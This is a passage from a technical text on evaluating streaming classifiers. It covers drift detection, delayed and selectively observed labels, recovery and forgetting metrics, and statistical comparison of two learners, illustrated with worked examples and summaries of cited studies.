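DDM's average hides a large difference between classifiers. When recall and specificity were equal, DDM raised no extra alarms, as expected from the formula for accuracy. When recall was 90% and specificity was 70%, its alarm rate was up to 70 points higher. The detector that keeps a separate memory for each class avoids these alarms, but it misses some drops in specificity that DDM detects. It also needs enough positive examples to detect a drop in recall. In streams of 1,000 examples, it detected 19% of these drops when about 25 positives followed the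 change, and 85% when about 250 did.

The result also held on real data with artificial class proportions. Prati and de Faria trained classifiers on the electricity, Airlines, NSL-KDD and Covertype data, froze them, and drew examples class by class to set the proportions. The detector with a separate memory for each class raised no extra alarms, while the version with ordinary fading raised 7 points more on the first three datasets and 11.5 points more on Covertype. Prati and de Faria give no DDM results for these streams, so the comparison with an error-rate detector comes only from the simulations.

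The method no longer worked when the examples of each class kept their original order. On the electricity and Airlines data, the detector raised an alarm in 68% to 99% of the runs without an imposed change. With thresholds high enough to prevent these alarms, it could detect almost none of the drift that the experimenters added. The original order contains both real changes within each class and correlated mistakes, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. Because the classifiers were frozen, it also doesn't show how the detector would behave with a learner that adapts.

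With more than two classes, specificity depends on the class proportions, because each class's negatives are a mixture of the other classes. In NSL-KDD, a fivefold increase in two rare attack types lowered the specificity for normal traffic from 95.5% to 88.0%, although the classifier stayed the same. Tracking how often the model predicts each label for each true class avoids this problem. Detectors built on these rates raised almost no extra alarms. In a simulation with three classes where each class was mistaken only for the next, detectors that used recall and specificity raised alarms 40 to 74 percentage points more often.

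Recall and specificity also change when the mix of inputs within a class changes, even if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If spammers send more of the messages the filter often misses, its recall falls without any change in what counts as spam. *What Changed?* (2026) set the thresholds of error-rate detectors to give no false alarms on stationary streams, then tested the detectors on a stream where only the inputs changed. Every detector for which such a threshold existed still raised an alarm, which would have led to needless retraining.

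## Labels that arrive late or never

In the standard test-then-train loop, each label arrives before the learner makes its next prediction. That is realistic for an electricity market that publishes a price every half hour. But a bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when the customer's dispute is settled. A diagnosis has to wait for laboratory results, and a borrower may default months after receiving a loan. Some labels never arrive. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

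### The loop with a queue

When labels come late, the evaluator has to keep each prediction until its label arrives:

```
model ← untrained, queue ← empty
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...
    receive the input x_t
    p_t ← model(x_t)                        (predict)
    add (t, x_t, p_t) to the queue
    for each label y_k that arrives now
        take (k, x_k, p_k) out of the queue
        e_k ← L(y_k, p_k)                   (score the stored prediction)
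        model ← train((x_k, y_k), model)    (update)
```

If every label arrives at once, the queue empties at each step and this is the standard loop.

When the label y_k arrives, the evaluator must score the prediction stored when x_k arrived. If the code instead applies the current model to x_k and the delay is constant, that model has trained on labels 1 to k − 1, as in the standard loop. The result is the ordinary test-then-train score, and the delay has no effect on it.

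Many predictions can also be due at the same time. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl (2026), in *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction*, used activity logs from a South African university to predict at the end of each week which students would be inactive in a course the following week. The outcome became known seven days later. Because courses start on different dates, they ordered the predictions by calendar time, not by week of the course. At each prediction time, the model first trained on all newly known outcomes in one batch, then stayed fixed for every prediction due at that time. If the model were updated between two such predictions, the second would use information the first lacked, and the score would depend on the order of the records in the file.

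The delay also matters at the boundary between two periods of the data. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl set aside a period of 32,815 predictions for adjusting the models' probabilities and alert thresholds, but used only the 31,633 whose outcomes were known by the end of that period. On the 49,329 predictions that followed, the three learners had AUCs between 0.755 and 0.774. They did not run the same learners with the timing rules relaxed, so the study doesn't show how much a careless protocol would have inflated these figures.

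### A window of 1,000 with a delay of 500

When labels arrive late, the learner adapts later because it trains on older examples, and the evaluator sees the result later because the newest prediction it can score is as old as the label delay.

The earlier drift example shows both. A learner's error jumps from 10% to 50% at a drift, and its excess error then shrinks by about 63% every 200 examples. If every label arrives 500 examples late, the error stays at 50% until the first labels from the new concept arrive, as it does with the deliberate gap in near-future accuracy. The drift therefore causes 0.4 · 500 + 80 = 280 extra mistakes instead of 80. The evaluator averages the last 1,000 losses to arrive.

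| Examples since the drift | True error, delay 500 | Window, delay 500 | Window, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 500 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 13.3% | 30.0% | 17.9% |
| 1,500 | 10.3% | 37.3% | 10.7% |
| 2,000 | 10.0% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| 2,500 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 10.0% |

Five hundred examples after the drift, the model is wrong half the time, but the windowed error is still at its normal 10%. The windowed error peaks at 37.3% after 1,500 examples, when the true error is back to 10.3%. A drift detector that monitors the losses also can't raise a justified alarm during the first 500 examples.

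The window covers predictions made between 500 and 1,500 steps ago, so their average age is about 1,000 steps instead of 500. Shortening the window to 100 steps would reduce the average age only to 550, because the labels would still arrive 500 steps late. Once the experiment is finished, plotting each loss at the time of its prediction can remove the delay from the curve, but not the 200 additional mistakes.

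Some evaluators define the window as the latest w predictions, whether or not their labels have arrived. With w = 1,000 and a delay of 500, only the older half of the window can contribute to the score, so more windows have no labeled example of a rare class. Prati and de Faria show that a delay of Δ changes the probability of such a window from the earlier (1 − p)^W to (1 − p)^(W − Δ). For a fraud rate of 0.1%, the probability rises from 37% to 61%. If the delay is as long as the window, no prediction in the window has a label.

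### Predictions made while waiting

In many applications, the model can revise a prediction before the label arrives. A display at a bus stop updates the expected arrival time until the bus comes. Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, therefore score three kinds of prediction for each example:

- **The first prediction**, which the model makes when the input arrives. Its accuracy matters to someone who has to act immediately, such as a bank approving a payment.
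- **The predictions made while waiting.** The evaluator divides each waiting period into 100 equal parts and computes the accuracy for each part. An average of these accuracies measures how good the predictions on the bus-stop display were over the whole wait.
- **The last prediction**, made just before the learner trains on the label. Its accuracy is the ordinary test-then-train score, which is useful if labels really do arrive at once.

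To average over the wait, they weight the accuracies by their position in it. If A₀ is the accuracy of the first predictions and A_b the accuracy in part b of B, the combined score is

Ψ = Σ A_b · a^(−b/B) / Σ a^(−b/B), with both sums over b = 0, ..., B

With a = 1, all parts count equally, which suits the bus stop. With a = 2, the first predictions count twice as much as those in the last part. Larger values of a suit problems such as bankruptcy, where an early warning is more useful than a late one. The sum excludes the last prediction.

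Grzenda and colleagues turned the electricity data into a task of predicting price changes at least 24 hours ahead. On Covertype, where labels have no natural delay, they imposed a delay of 1,000 examples. The table gives accuracies for some of their seven methods, with a = 2. The adaptive random forest is an ensemble of decision trees designed for changing data.

| Stream and method | First prediction | While waiting (Ψ) | Last prediction |
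|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, no-change | 49.78% | 51.93% | 85.37% |
| Electricity, majority class | 57.51% | 57.51% | 57.56% |
| Electricity, nearest neighbours | 64.36% | 62.95% | 71.58% |
| Electricity, adaptive random forest | 57.00% | 56.88% | 68.27% |
| Covertype, no-change | 34.20% | 38.58% | 70.51% |
| Covertype, naive Bayes | 61.09% | 64.19% | 70.92% |
| Covertype, adaptive random forest | 51.12% | 58.08% | 80.87% |

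The no-change classifier is the best of the seven on the electricity data when judged by the last prediction, which is made after the label from half an hour earlier has arrived. Its first predictions, made a day ahead, are no better than random guessing. On Covertype, the forest is the best method by the last prediction, but by the first it is the worst of the five that learn from the inputs. The standard loop can therefore rank methods wrongly for a system that has to act a day before the label arrives.

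Revising a prediction does not always improve it. On the electricity data, the nearest-neighbour method was less accurate between roughly 15% and 45% of the way through the wait for a label than at the start. Grzenda and colleagues attribute this to periodic changes in the data, which mean that the most recent records are not always the most similar to the one being predicted.

When every wait for a label is divided into 100 parts, part 50 is the halfway point, whether the wait lasts ten minutes or ten months. The average therefore doesn't measure performance at a fixed lead time, such as how often the model predicts a machine failure a full day ahead.

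### How much delay costs

An earlier study by Parreira and Prati (2026), summarised by Prati and de Faria, covered eleven datasets and seven levels of delay and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew. Awad and Sengar tested 15 learners on six artificial and six real streams with simulated delays and found that the size of the loss depends heavily on the stream. Nine of the learners use oversampling, meaning they train more often on the rare class or on synthetic examples of it. Delay could make oversampling harmful, because after a drift the learner would generate synthetic examples of the old concept.

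On the real streams, Awad and Sengar set the delay to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the stream's length and measured the G-mean of the first predictions. On Covertype, the longest delay cut the G-mean of several methods by more than half compared with no delay. On the electricity data, most of the loss came with the shortest delay, about 45 records or one day, and longer delays lowered the G-mean only slightly more. This fits the fact that consecutive labels in the stream often repeat, so the last known label is a useful predictor when it is recent but not when it is a day old. On a stream of credit applications and one of card payments, where a detector found at most one drift, the scores hardly changed.

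The number of drifts detected was a poor predictor of how much label delay hurt. The detector found 74 drifts on a stream of insect measurements, where delay did almost no harm, and only 45 on Covertype.

Awad and Sengar also let the models revise their predictions after every 100 new labels and scored the last revision. On the artificial streams, this raised the G-mean of every oversampling method, by 0.10 to 0.14 at the longest delay, and the revised score was almost the same for every delay. The delay made little difference largely because of the design: the last revision comes at most 100 labels before the true label, so its score is close to the ordinary test-then-train score however long the wait was. The gain is useful only if a late correction is useful. For example, a bank can still investigate a payment it approved three weeks ago but may not get the money back.

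On the real streams, the gains reached 0.25 on Covertype but were mostly between 0.005 and 0.025 on the electricity data, and some revisions made the score worse. Awad and Sengar then asked whether methods with oversampling gained more from revision than the same learners without it. Of nine pairs, only the naive Bayes pair showed a significant difference, which averaged 0.042. Even this evidence is weaker than its p-value of 0.0001 suggests. The test treats 15 results as separate observations, although they come from five streams at three delays each, and it includes only cases where revision had helped the oversampling method.

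### When the model decides which labels exist

If the labels that arrive are a random sample, the score is noisier but unbiased. The score becomes biased when the model's decisions determine which examples get a label.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them would default. The model flags 150 applicants as likely defaulters, and 100 of these would default. Its recall is 50%, its specificity is 750/800, or 93.8%, and its accuracy is 85%. The bank lends to the other 850 and sees only their outcomes. The model missed every defaulter among them, so the measured recall is 0%. The measured specificity is 100%, and the measured accuracy is 750/850, or 88.2%. More applicants or a longer window would not correct these figures.

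The bank can obtain some of the missing labels by granting loans to a random tenth of the flagged applicants. On average, this adds 10 defaulters and 5 people who repay. If the evaluator pools them with the rest, the recall is 10/110, or 9%, which is still far too low. Because the bank sampled one in ten, each of these 15 people should count ten times, which gives a recall of 100/200, the true 50%. This correction, inverse-propensity weighting, requires the evaluator to know the probability that each example would get a label. It is also noisy because a few heavily weighted cases have a large effect on the result.

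### Counting pending cases by probability

Prati and de Faria propose filling the gap with an interim estimate. It works in three steps:

1. When an example arrives, the evaluator converts the model's score into a calibrated probability for each class. It learns the conversion from the labels that have already arrived.
2. It counts the example in fractions. A flagged payment with a 70% probability of fraud adds 0.7 to the frauds caught and 0.3 to the false alarms.
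3. If the label arrives, the evaluator removes the fractions and counts the true outcome. If it never arrives, the fractions stay until the example leaves the window or fades.

In the loan example, suppose the calibrated probabilities of the 150 flagged applicants average two thirds. The evaluator then counts 100 expected defaulters among them and gets the correct recall of 50%. If the probabilities averaged 80%, the evaluator would count 120 defaulters and report a recall of 120/220, or 54.5%. The bias of the estimate thus depends on the calibration error for the unlabelled cases, which the evaluator cannot detect without labels from random checks of flagged cases.

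Raw scores are a poor substitute for calibrated ones. On the card payments from the previous section, the learner flagged about a quarter of the stream although frauds were very rare, so its true F1 was 0.012. When Prati and de Faria used the learner's raw scores as probabilities, they estimated an F1 of 0.947, because the scores agreed with the learner's own decisions.

They then tested calibrated probabilities on the payments and on NSL-KDD, the network connections from the previous section, with the labels grouped into normal traffic and attacks. The labels are real, but Prati and de Faria simulated which ones the evaluator could see, revealing all the unflagged cases and a random 10% of the flagged ones. The table shows how far the estimated recall was from its true value, in percentage points, averaged over 15 runs. The weighting column uses the exact probability of a check, which is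 known because the checks were simulated.

| Stream and average delay | Known labels only | Interim estimate | Inverse-propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, no delay | −42.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Card payments, 300 examples | −41.6 | −14.0 | −0.4 |
| Network connections, no delay | −23.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Network connections, 300 examples | −24.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The interim estimate recovered recall on the network data at every delay, but on the card payments only without a delay. With the delay, it also underestimated the payments' F1 by about two thirds. On the network data, it underestimated specificity by 7 points and precision by 9 points, while using the known labels alone gave errors of 4 and 0.1 points. In one run that Prati and de Faria examined more closely, the unlabelled flagged connections had an average calibrated attack probability of 86%, but 96% of them were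 attacks.

Weighting did better here, but those scores covered the whole stream. With a fading factor of 0.999 on the card payments, the evaluator's memory held the equivalent of fewer than two frauds, and the weighted recall was 29 points too low on average and varied widely between runs.

The interim estimate can also make an accurate score less accurate. In a simulated credit stream, every label eventually arrived, but defaults took 60 steps on average and repayments took 5. Recall computed from the known labels was 0.3 points below the true value, while the interim estimate was 5.5 points too high. Most early labels came from people who repaid, so the cases still waiting for labels defaulted more often than even well-calibrated probabilities implied.

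When the label delay is longer than the window, the windowed score is computed only from the model's calibrated probabilities, with no observed outcomes. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria with a window of 100 and an average delay of 150, the estimated recall was still within 1 point of the true value, but they had made the probabilities by adding a little noise to the true ones. On a live stream, if drift made the probabilities wrong, the score would not show it until labels from the new concept had arrived and changed the calibration.

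## Slow adaptation, harder concepts and forgotten knowledge

After a drift, the sliding-window error includes both mistakes that a better learner would have avoided and mistakes that no learner could avoid. An error of 20% may mean that the learner has adapted perfectly to a concept whose Bayes error is 20%, or that it has not adapted at all to an easier one.

### Different drifts with the same curve

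Suppose an electricity stream has two inputs, the time of day and whether demand is high or low. At first, whatever the hour, the price goes UP with probability 95% when demand is high and DOWN with probability 95% when it is low. The learner has found this rule, so its error is 5%, which is also the Bayes error.

In one version of the drift, the market becomes more erratic and both probabilities fall to 80%. The learner's error rises to 20%, and no training can lower it because the old rule is still the best one.

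In another version, the probabilities stay at 95%, but the relation reverses between 4 pm and 8 pm, when high demand usually means DOWN. A learner that keeps the old rule is wrong 5% of the time during twenty hours of the day and 95% during the other four. Its average error is (20 · 5% + 4 · 95%)/24, or 20%, while the Bayes error is still 5%.

With w = 1,000, the expected error rises from 5% to 20% over about three weeks in both versions and stays there. A better learner could avoid 150 mistakes per 1,000 records in the version with the reversal, but none in the other.

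A drop in difficulty can also hide a failure to adapt. If the market was erratic before the drift and becomes predictable just as the evening relation reverses, a learner that keeps the old rule has an error of 20% throughout.

| Drift | Error before | Error after | Bayes error after | Avoidable error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels become noisier | 5% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Evening relation reverses | 5% | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
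| Evening relation reverses, labels become less noisy | 20% | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

The Bayes error also depends on the inputs. In the second version, if a learner receives the demand but not the time, the label is UP with probability (20 · 95% + 4 · 5%)/24 = 80% when demand is high. The Bayes error for that learner is 20%, so once its error reaches 20% it cannot improve further.

*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) works out when a rise in error is a reliable sign that retraining would help. If the learner is consistent and the lowest error its models can reach is the same before and after the drift, a model's error rises exactly when retraining would help. If that lowest error changes, the test-then-train error can raise false alarms and miss outdated models, as in the first and last rows of the table.

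Their proofs include a case where the relation between inputs and labels never changes. The label is positive when two numbers x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. Before the drift, x₁ is always negative, so a linear model that predicts "positive" whenever x₂ is negative is always right. After the drift, x₁ is always positive, and the same model is always wrong. No linear model is good on both halves, so a linear learner has to lose accuracy on the old half to learn the new one.

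### A learner trained only on the new concept

Training a second copy of the learner on only the new concept can distinguish a harder concept from slow adaptation. In the invented market, this copy's error would approach 5% after the evening reversal but could not fall below 20% after the increase in noise.

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2015), in *Recovery analysis for adaptive learning from non-stationary data streams*, turn this idea into an experiment with three streams. Stream A contains only the old concept and stream B only the new one. Stream C draws each example from A with probability λ(t) and otherwise from B, where

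λ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(4(t − t₀)/b))

t₀ is the midpoint of the drift and b sets its width. The same learner runs on all three streams under test-then-train evaluation. Its accuracy on C should start at its level on A, fall during the drift and then climb towards its level on B.

Shaker and Hüllermeier summarise the result in two numbers. The duration is the time from when accuracy on C drops below 95% of accuracy on A until it recovers to 95% of accuracy on B, divided by the length of the stream. The maximum performance loss is the largest relative drop of C below the lower of the two reference curves.

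The measured drop and recovery time both depend on how the evaluator smooths the curve. In the earlier drift example, where the error jumps from 10% to 50% and then recovers, the true accuracy drops by 44% of its old level and takes 437 examples to regain 95% of that level. Measured on a window of 1,000, the drop is 9% and the recovery phase lasts about 950 examples. Dividing the recovery time by the stream's length adds another arbitrary factor, so a count of examples is easier to compare between studies.

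A gradual drift can also raise the Bayes error while it lasts. Shaker and Hüllermeier took 8,124 mushroom records, labelled edible or poisonous, and made stream B by swapping the two labels. Halfway through the drift, each mushroom is equally likely to carry either label, so no model can be right more than half the time. They also give a reference accuracy for the drift phase, max{λα, (1 − λ)β}, where λ is the share of examples that come from A, and α and β are the accuracies that the learner reaches on A and B. Some model has at least this accuracy on the mixture, because the model for A is right on a share α of the examples from A, even if it is wrong on all the examples from B.

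On the mushroom data, a learner that stores examples and an adaptive Hoeffding tree both recovered fully, though the tree's accuracy fell drastically during the drift. On 20,000 images of letters whose labels shifted by one place, only the learner that stores examples recovered. In a regression task, a fuzzy-rule learner called FLEXFIS failed to recover when the target changed from a simple function to a harder one, but recovered from the reverse change. The harder target alone doesn't explain the failure, because recovery is judged against FLEXFIS's own performance on that target.

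This reference is limited because a weak algorithm can match its fresh copy and still be far from the Bayes error. The fresh copy also starts without knowledge that may still be useful. After the evening reversal, the old rule is still right for twenty hours a day, so a learner that keeps most of it should beat the fresh copy for some time.

### Regret, deterioration and restoration time

Regret counts avoidable mistakes over a whole stream. If rᵢ is the learner's conditional risk on example i and rᵢ* is the lowest risk that any allowed model has on that example, then

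regret = Σ (rᵢ − rᵢ*)

Regret compares the learner with the best sequence of models, in which the model may change at every drift. After 1,000 records of the new concept, the regret in the invented market is 0 if the labels became noisier and 150 if the evening relation reversed. Comparing the learner with the best single model would be too lenient. On the property reader's stream, any single model that judges articles by the type of home is wrong half the time, so even a mediocre learner would beat it.

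*DriftSurf* (2020) presents a learner that switches to a recovery mode when it detects a possible drift. The paper bounds both the time the learner needs to recover from an abrupt drift and its risk in the stationary period that follows.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) compares learners with an upper and a lower reference. The upper reference is a Hoeffding tree that is told of each drift after 100 examples and always reuses the right stored model when a concept returns, and the lower is a Hoeffding tree that never adapts. On some datasets the gap between them is small, so even perfect adaptation would hardly raise the score, and ranking learners on these datasets reveals little about how well they adapt.

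Haug and colleagues define two measures that use the learner's own past as the reference. For a drift at time t_d and a window of W steps,

deterioration = (mean loss over the W steps from t_d onwards) − (mean loss over the W steps before t_d)

restoration time = t_res − t_d

where t_res is the first step from t_d onwards at which the loss is no higher than the mean loss over the W steps before the drift. The deterioration is the amount by which the error over a window of W rises in the first W steps after the drift. In the earlier drift example it is 7.9 points for W = 1,000.

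Neither measure distinguishes a harder concept from poor adaptation. In the invented market, the error rises by 15 points whether the labels became noisier or the evening relation reversed, and it doesn't return to 5% in either case. Comparing the error with that of a fresh copy of the model, instead of with the old level, would separate the two.

Measuring restoration time also requires more than one example per step. With the 0-1 loss on single examples, any correct prediction has a loss of 0 and ends the count. In the earlier drift example, the first prediction after the drift has a 50% chance of being right, and the restoration time is then zero even though the learner is at its worst. With batches of 100, an error rate near 10% still has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a batch with few errors by chance can end the count too early.

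### What an evaluator can do on a real stream

Most of these references require knowing when the drift occurred, and exact regret also requires knowing the best possible risk. Neither is usually known for real streams. A fall in accuracy is not enough to show when the drift occurred, because noisy data or a poorly fitted model can also cause it, as Souza and colleagues point out.

Some real datasets have recorded changes. Souza and colleagues built 11 streams from optical sensor recordings of insect wingbeats, varying the temperature and humidity around the insects as they flew. Haug and colleagues list these streams and an IQ-test dataset in which the tasks switch between blocks, but still see a fundamental shortage of suitable data. Shaker and Hüllermeier suggest building a drift from real records instead, for example by moving from ratings of red wine to ratings of white wine. This makes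 the drift point certain, though the drift is artificial.

On a live stream, an evaluator can use two reference models without knowing when drift occurred. The first is a frozen copy of the model, which predicts the same records as the learner and shows how much the updates since the freeze have helped. The second is an untrained copy of the learner, started every month, for example. If the new copy overtakes the older learner on the same records, outdated knowledge is probably hurting the older one. If it doesn't, the concept may be hard or the algorithm weak, and trying a different kind of algorithm may help to tell which. The gap in error between the learner and the best model tried is a lower limit on the learner's regret, apart from chance, since an untried model might do better.

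### What the score says about old concepts

Test-then-train evaluation scores each model only on the current concept. A learner can forget every older concept without lowering its score until one of them returns, which is how OverAdapt could score high while retaining little.

Suppose two learners process a stream that starts with concept A. One restarts at every drift and makes 80 extra mistakes each time. The other stores a model for each concept. It makes 120 extra mistakes on a new concept, because it tries the stored models first, but only 20 when an old concept returns.

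| Next concept | Total extra mistakes, restarting learner | Total extra mistakes, storing learner |
|---|---|---|
| B, new | 80 | 120 |
| C, new | 160 | 240 |
| A, returning | 240 | 260 |
| B, returning | 320 | 280 |

An evaluation that ended after concept C would favour the restarting learner, because the storing learner takes the lead only at the second return. To detect the storing learner's advantage earlier, an evaluator has to test both models directly on old concepts.

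### The 2026 guide to streaming continual learning

Cossu, Giannini and colleagues combine the two kinds of test in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026). They compute kappa over the last 1,000 examples and restart the window at each drift, so for the next 1,000 steps the window covers only predictions made since the drift.

Restarting the window at the drift removes the misleading rise in error that an ordinary window shows. In the earlier drift example, 100 examples after the drift, the true error is 34.3%, while the ordinary window of 1,000 shows 13.1% and the restarted one 41.5%. The restarted window's error falls from the start, as the true error does, but it stays too high because the window includes every early mistake, like ADWIN's window after a cut. The two windows agree from 1,000 examples after the drift onwards. The restarted score is noisy at first, and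 the method needs a drift time that is the same for every learner.

Cossu and colleagues also save a checkpoint, a copy of the model, at the end of each concept and test it on held-out examples of every concept so far. Let K(i, j) be the kappa of the checkpoint saved after concept i on the test set of concept j. With N concepts,

K_avg = Σ K(i, j) / (N(N + 1)/2), with the sum over all j ≤ i

BWT = Σ [K(i, j) − K(j, j)] / (N(N − 1)/2), with the sum over all j < i

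BWT stands for backward transfer. It is negative when later training has lowered the score on earlier concepts.

Both streams use MNIST digits and have five concepts each. In the first, the task is always to tell odd digits from even ones, but each concept brings a new pair of digits. In the second, all ten digits appear throughout, and the task changes with each concept to whether a digit is even, greater than 4, a multiple of three, prime (counting 1), or between 2 and 5. The adaptive random forest represents methods built for quick adaptation. The other three methods use the same small neural network. One simply keeps training, one also replays images from a memory of 500 (experience replay), and one, AGEM, adjusts each update so that it doesn't raise the loss on stored images.

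| Method | New digits, K_avg | New digits, BWT | New questions, K_avg | New questions, BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | −0.83 | 0.24 | −1.06 |
| Network, no protection | 0.46 | −0.77 | 0.24 | −1.00 |
| Network with AGEM | 0.89 | −0.13 | 0.24 | −0.99 |
| Network with replay | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.27 | −0.85 |

On the stream with new digits, the unprotected network had the best windowed score, and the two protected networks were slightly behind. Choosing by windowed score would therefore have favored a network that forgot most of what it had learned over one that kept nearly all of it. Cossu and colleagues reduced each image to 30 numbers for all methods, using a procedure fitted to the whole of MNIST, so the inputs carry some information from later images. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods.

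When the questions changed, the forest had the best windowed score. Replay did poorly because the replayed images were labeled for an earlier question. With five concepts, if a method scores about equally well on each concept just after learning it, that score is K_avg − (2/3) · BWT, which gives about 0.95 for the forest, 0.91 for the unprotected network and 0.84 for replay.

When concepts contradict each other, backward transfer penalises a single model for answering the current question correctly. On this stream, for example, an answer such as "prime" often contradicts "even". If the digits are equally common, "yes" is label 1 and 0 counts as a multiple of three, a model that answers every current question perfectly has an average kappa of −0.17 on the other questions. Its K_avg would be 0.22 and its BWT −1.17. Swapping the labels for odd and even changes these to 0.33 and about −1.0. The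 forest's poor scores are close to both pairs, so they do not show a defect in it.

### Retention when concepts contradict each other

A fairer test lets the learner keep several models and choose between them. Giannini and colleagues did this with household electricity records, labelled by five successive rules that could contradict each other. A recurrent network that kept training had an average kappa of 0.70 over each new concept. A progressive network, which freezes its old part at each drift and adds a new one, had 0.71. K_avg was 0.18 for the recurrent network and 0.51 for the progressive one.

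On the old test sets, the progressive network used the labels of earlier test examples to choose among its parts, and fixed its choice after 500 examples. The plain network had no such help. Part of the gap between them therefore reflects how well the progressive network recognises a returning concept, as it would have to in use. Over the first 6,400 examples after a drift, the progressive network's kappa was 0.66 and the plain network's was 0.59, so stored knowledge helped it adapt on these streams.

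Real streams have no agreed boundaries between concepts, so an evaluator must choose them. *SoftModel* (2026) divides each stream into ten chronological stages and holds back the last tenth of each stage for testing. Its retention score is the final accuracy on the first concept divided by the accuracy just after learning it. On concepts that return, the adaptive random forest scored 0.96, although it forgot nearly everything in the MNIST experiments. A learner can relearn a concept when it returns, so the score reflects relearning as well as memory. The ratio also favours learners with low initial accuracy, and one tree learner scored 1.30 after starting from a much lower accuracy.

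The choice of task boundaries can change the conclusion about forgetting. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) split 40 weeks of network traffic into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and trained the same forecasting model on each version. For plain continued training, backward transfer was +0.36, +0.10 and −5.65, in thousandths of squared error. With replay it was +1.67, +0.45 and −1.95. Negative values mean forgetting, so the model appears to forget a lot with 44-day tasks but not with 9-day tasks. Filat and colleagues scaled the target separately within each task, so the errors are not in quite the same units across the three versions, but the change of sign is hard to attribute to scaling alone.

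### When forgetting is the right choice

If an old concept never returns, remembering it has no value, which is a good reason to design learners for quick adaptation. Once engineers replace a worn sensor, for example, readings with the old calibration do not come back, and a learner that still allows for them wastes memory and may adapt more slowly. Cossu and colleagues agree that forgetting can be desirable when a new concept contradicts an old one or when resources are limited.

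The right balance depends on how often concepts return. In the example with concepts A, B and C, storing models adds 40 mistakes for each new concept and prevents 60 for each return, so it reduces the total number of mistakes if there are more than two returns for every three new concepts. Summer patterns of electricity demand return every year, which favours storage. K_avg gives the same weight to a concept that will return next week and to one that will never return. An evaluator who knows the application can instead weight each old test set by how often its concept is likely to return.

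## Comparing two learners on one stream

Researchers often compare two learners by plotting both windowed errors and picking the lower curve. Suppose learner A has an error of 20% over the last 1,000 electricity records and learner B has 18%. Both predicted the same records, so only their disagreements affect the gap. If A alone was wrong on 60 records and B alone on 40, the gap is (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2 points. If two learners are equally good and disagree on a share q of the w records in the window, the gap has a standard error of √(q/w). Here q is 10%, so the standard error is 1 point and the observed gap is two standard errors.

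A gap of two standard errors in one window is weak evidence that one learner is better, because a reader looks at the whole curve, and the stream holds 45 non-overlapping windows of 1,000 records. The probability that two equally good learners would show a gap at least that large in one or more of these windows is nearly 90%. The formula for the standard error also treats disagreements between the learners as independent. Mistakes on this stream cluster, which raised the variance of one classifier's faded error ninefold. If disagreements cluster as much, the standard error of the gap is 3 points instead of 1. The plot also comes from one run over one ordering of the records, so it doesn't show how much the gap would change with another random seed or with drifts at other times.

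### The Q statistic

Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues condense the comparison into a single number:

Qᵢ(A, B) = log(Sᵢ(A) / Sᵢ(B))

Here Sᵢ(A) is the total loss of learner A up to example i. Q is positive when A has the larger total loss and negative when B does. It works with almost any loss function. If B is the no-change classifier and the logarithm is natural, kappa-temporal equals 1 − e^Q.

The totals have a long memory. Suppose A has made 2,000 mistakes after 10,000 records and B has made 1,800, so Q is 0.11. After a drift, A makes 150 mistakes in the next 1,000 records and B makes 300. Q is still positive, at 0.02, although A is now wrong half as often. Computed over the last 1,000 records alone, Q is −0.69. The alternative to a window is to fade both totals:

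Q = log((Lᵢ(A) + α · Sᵢ₋₁(A)) / (Lᵢ(B) + α · Sᵢ₋₁(B)))

where Lᵢ is the newest loss and S is now the faded total. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues tried all three versions on two neural networks that forecast electricity demand. Over the whole stream Q was always negative, while with a window of 250 or α = 0.995 it followed the changes in relative performance. They describe the negative values as an advantage for network B, but by their formula they mean that A had the lower loss.

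Q takes no account of chance. It is 0.69 for 20 mistakes against 10, and also for 2,000 against 1,000.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test does account for chance. Let n₀₁ be the number of examples that only A got wrong and n₁₀ the number that only B got wrong. The signed statistic is

M = sign(n₀₁ − n₁₀) · (n₀₁ − n₁₀)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀)

If the learners are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, so the difference n₀₁ − n₁₀ has a variance of about n₀₁ + n₁₀. The size of M follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.635 only 1% of the time. Suppose A alone is wrong on 70 of 1,000 records and B alone on 40. Then M = 900/110 = 8.2, which is significant at the 1% level. If the counts are 270 and 240, the gap in error rate is still 3 percentage points, but M = 900/510 = 1.8, which is not significant.

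Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues ran the test on SEA, an artificial stream with abrupt drifts. They compared an ordinary naive Bayes learner with one that starts a new model whenever it detects a drift. When computed over the entire stream, M rose above 6.635 and stayed there, so it no longer showed how the learners currently compared.

An early difference between the learners can affect the test long after they become equally good. Suppose that after 30,000 examples A alone has been wrong 1,600 times and B alone 1,000 times, so M is 138. If the learners are equally good from then on and disagree on 10% of the examples, it takes about 517,000 more examples for M to drop below the threshold.

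One remedy is to count disagreements only over a window, or to fade the counts. On SEA, a window and a fading factor with similar memory gave similar results, but whether the difference was significant depended on the fading factor. This is unavoidable, because the window size or fading factor determines how large a gap in error must be to be significant. If the learners disagree on 10% of examples, their error rates must differ by 8.1 percentage points with w = 100, 2.6 points with w = 1,000 and 0.4 points over the whole electricity stream.

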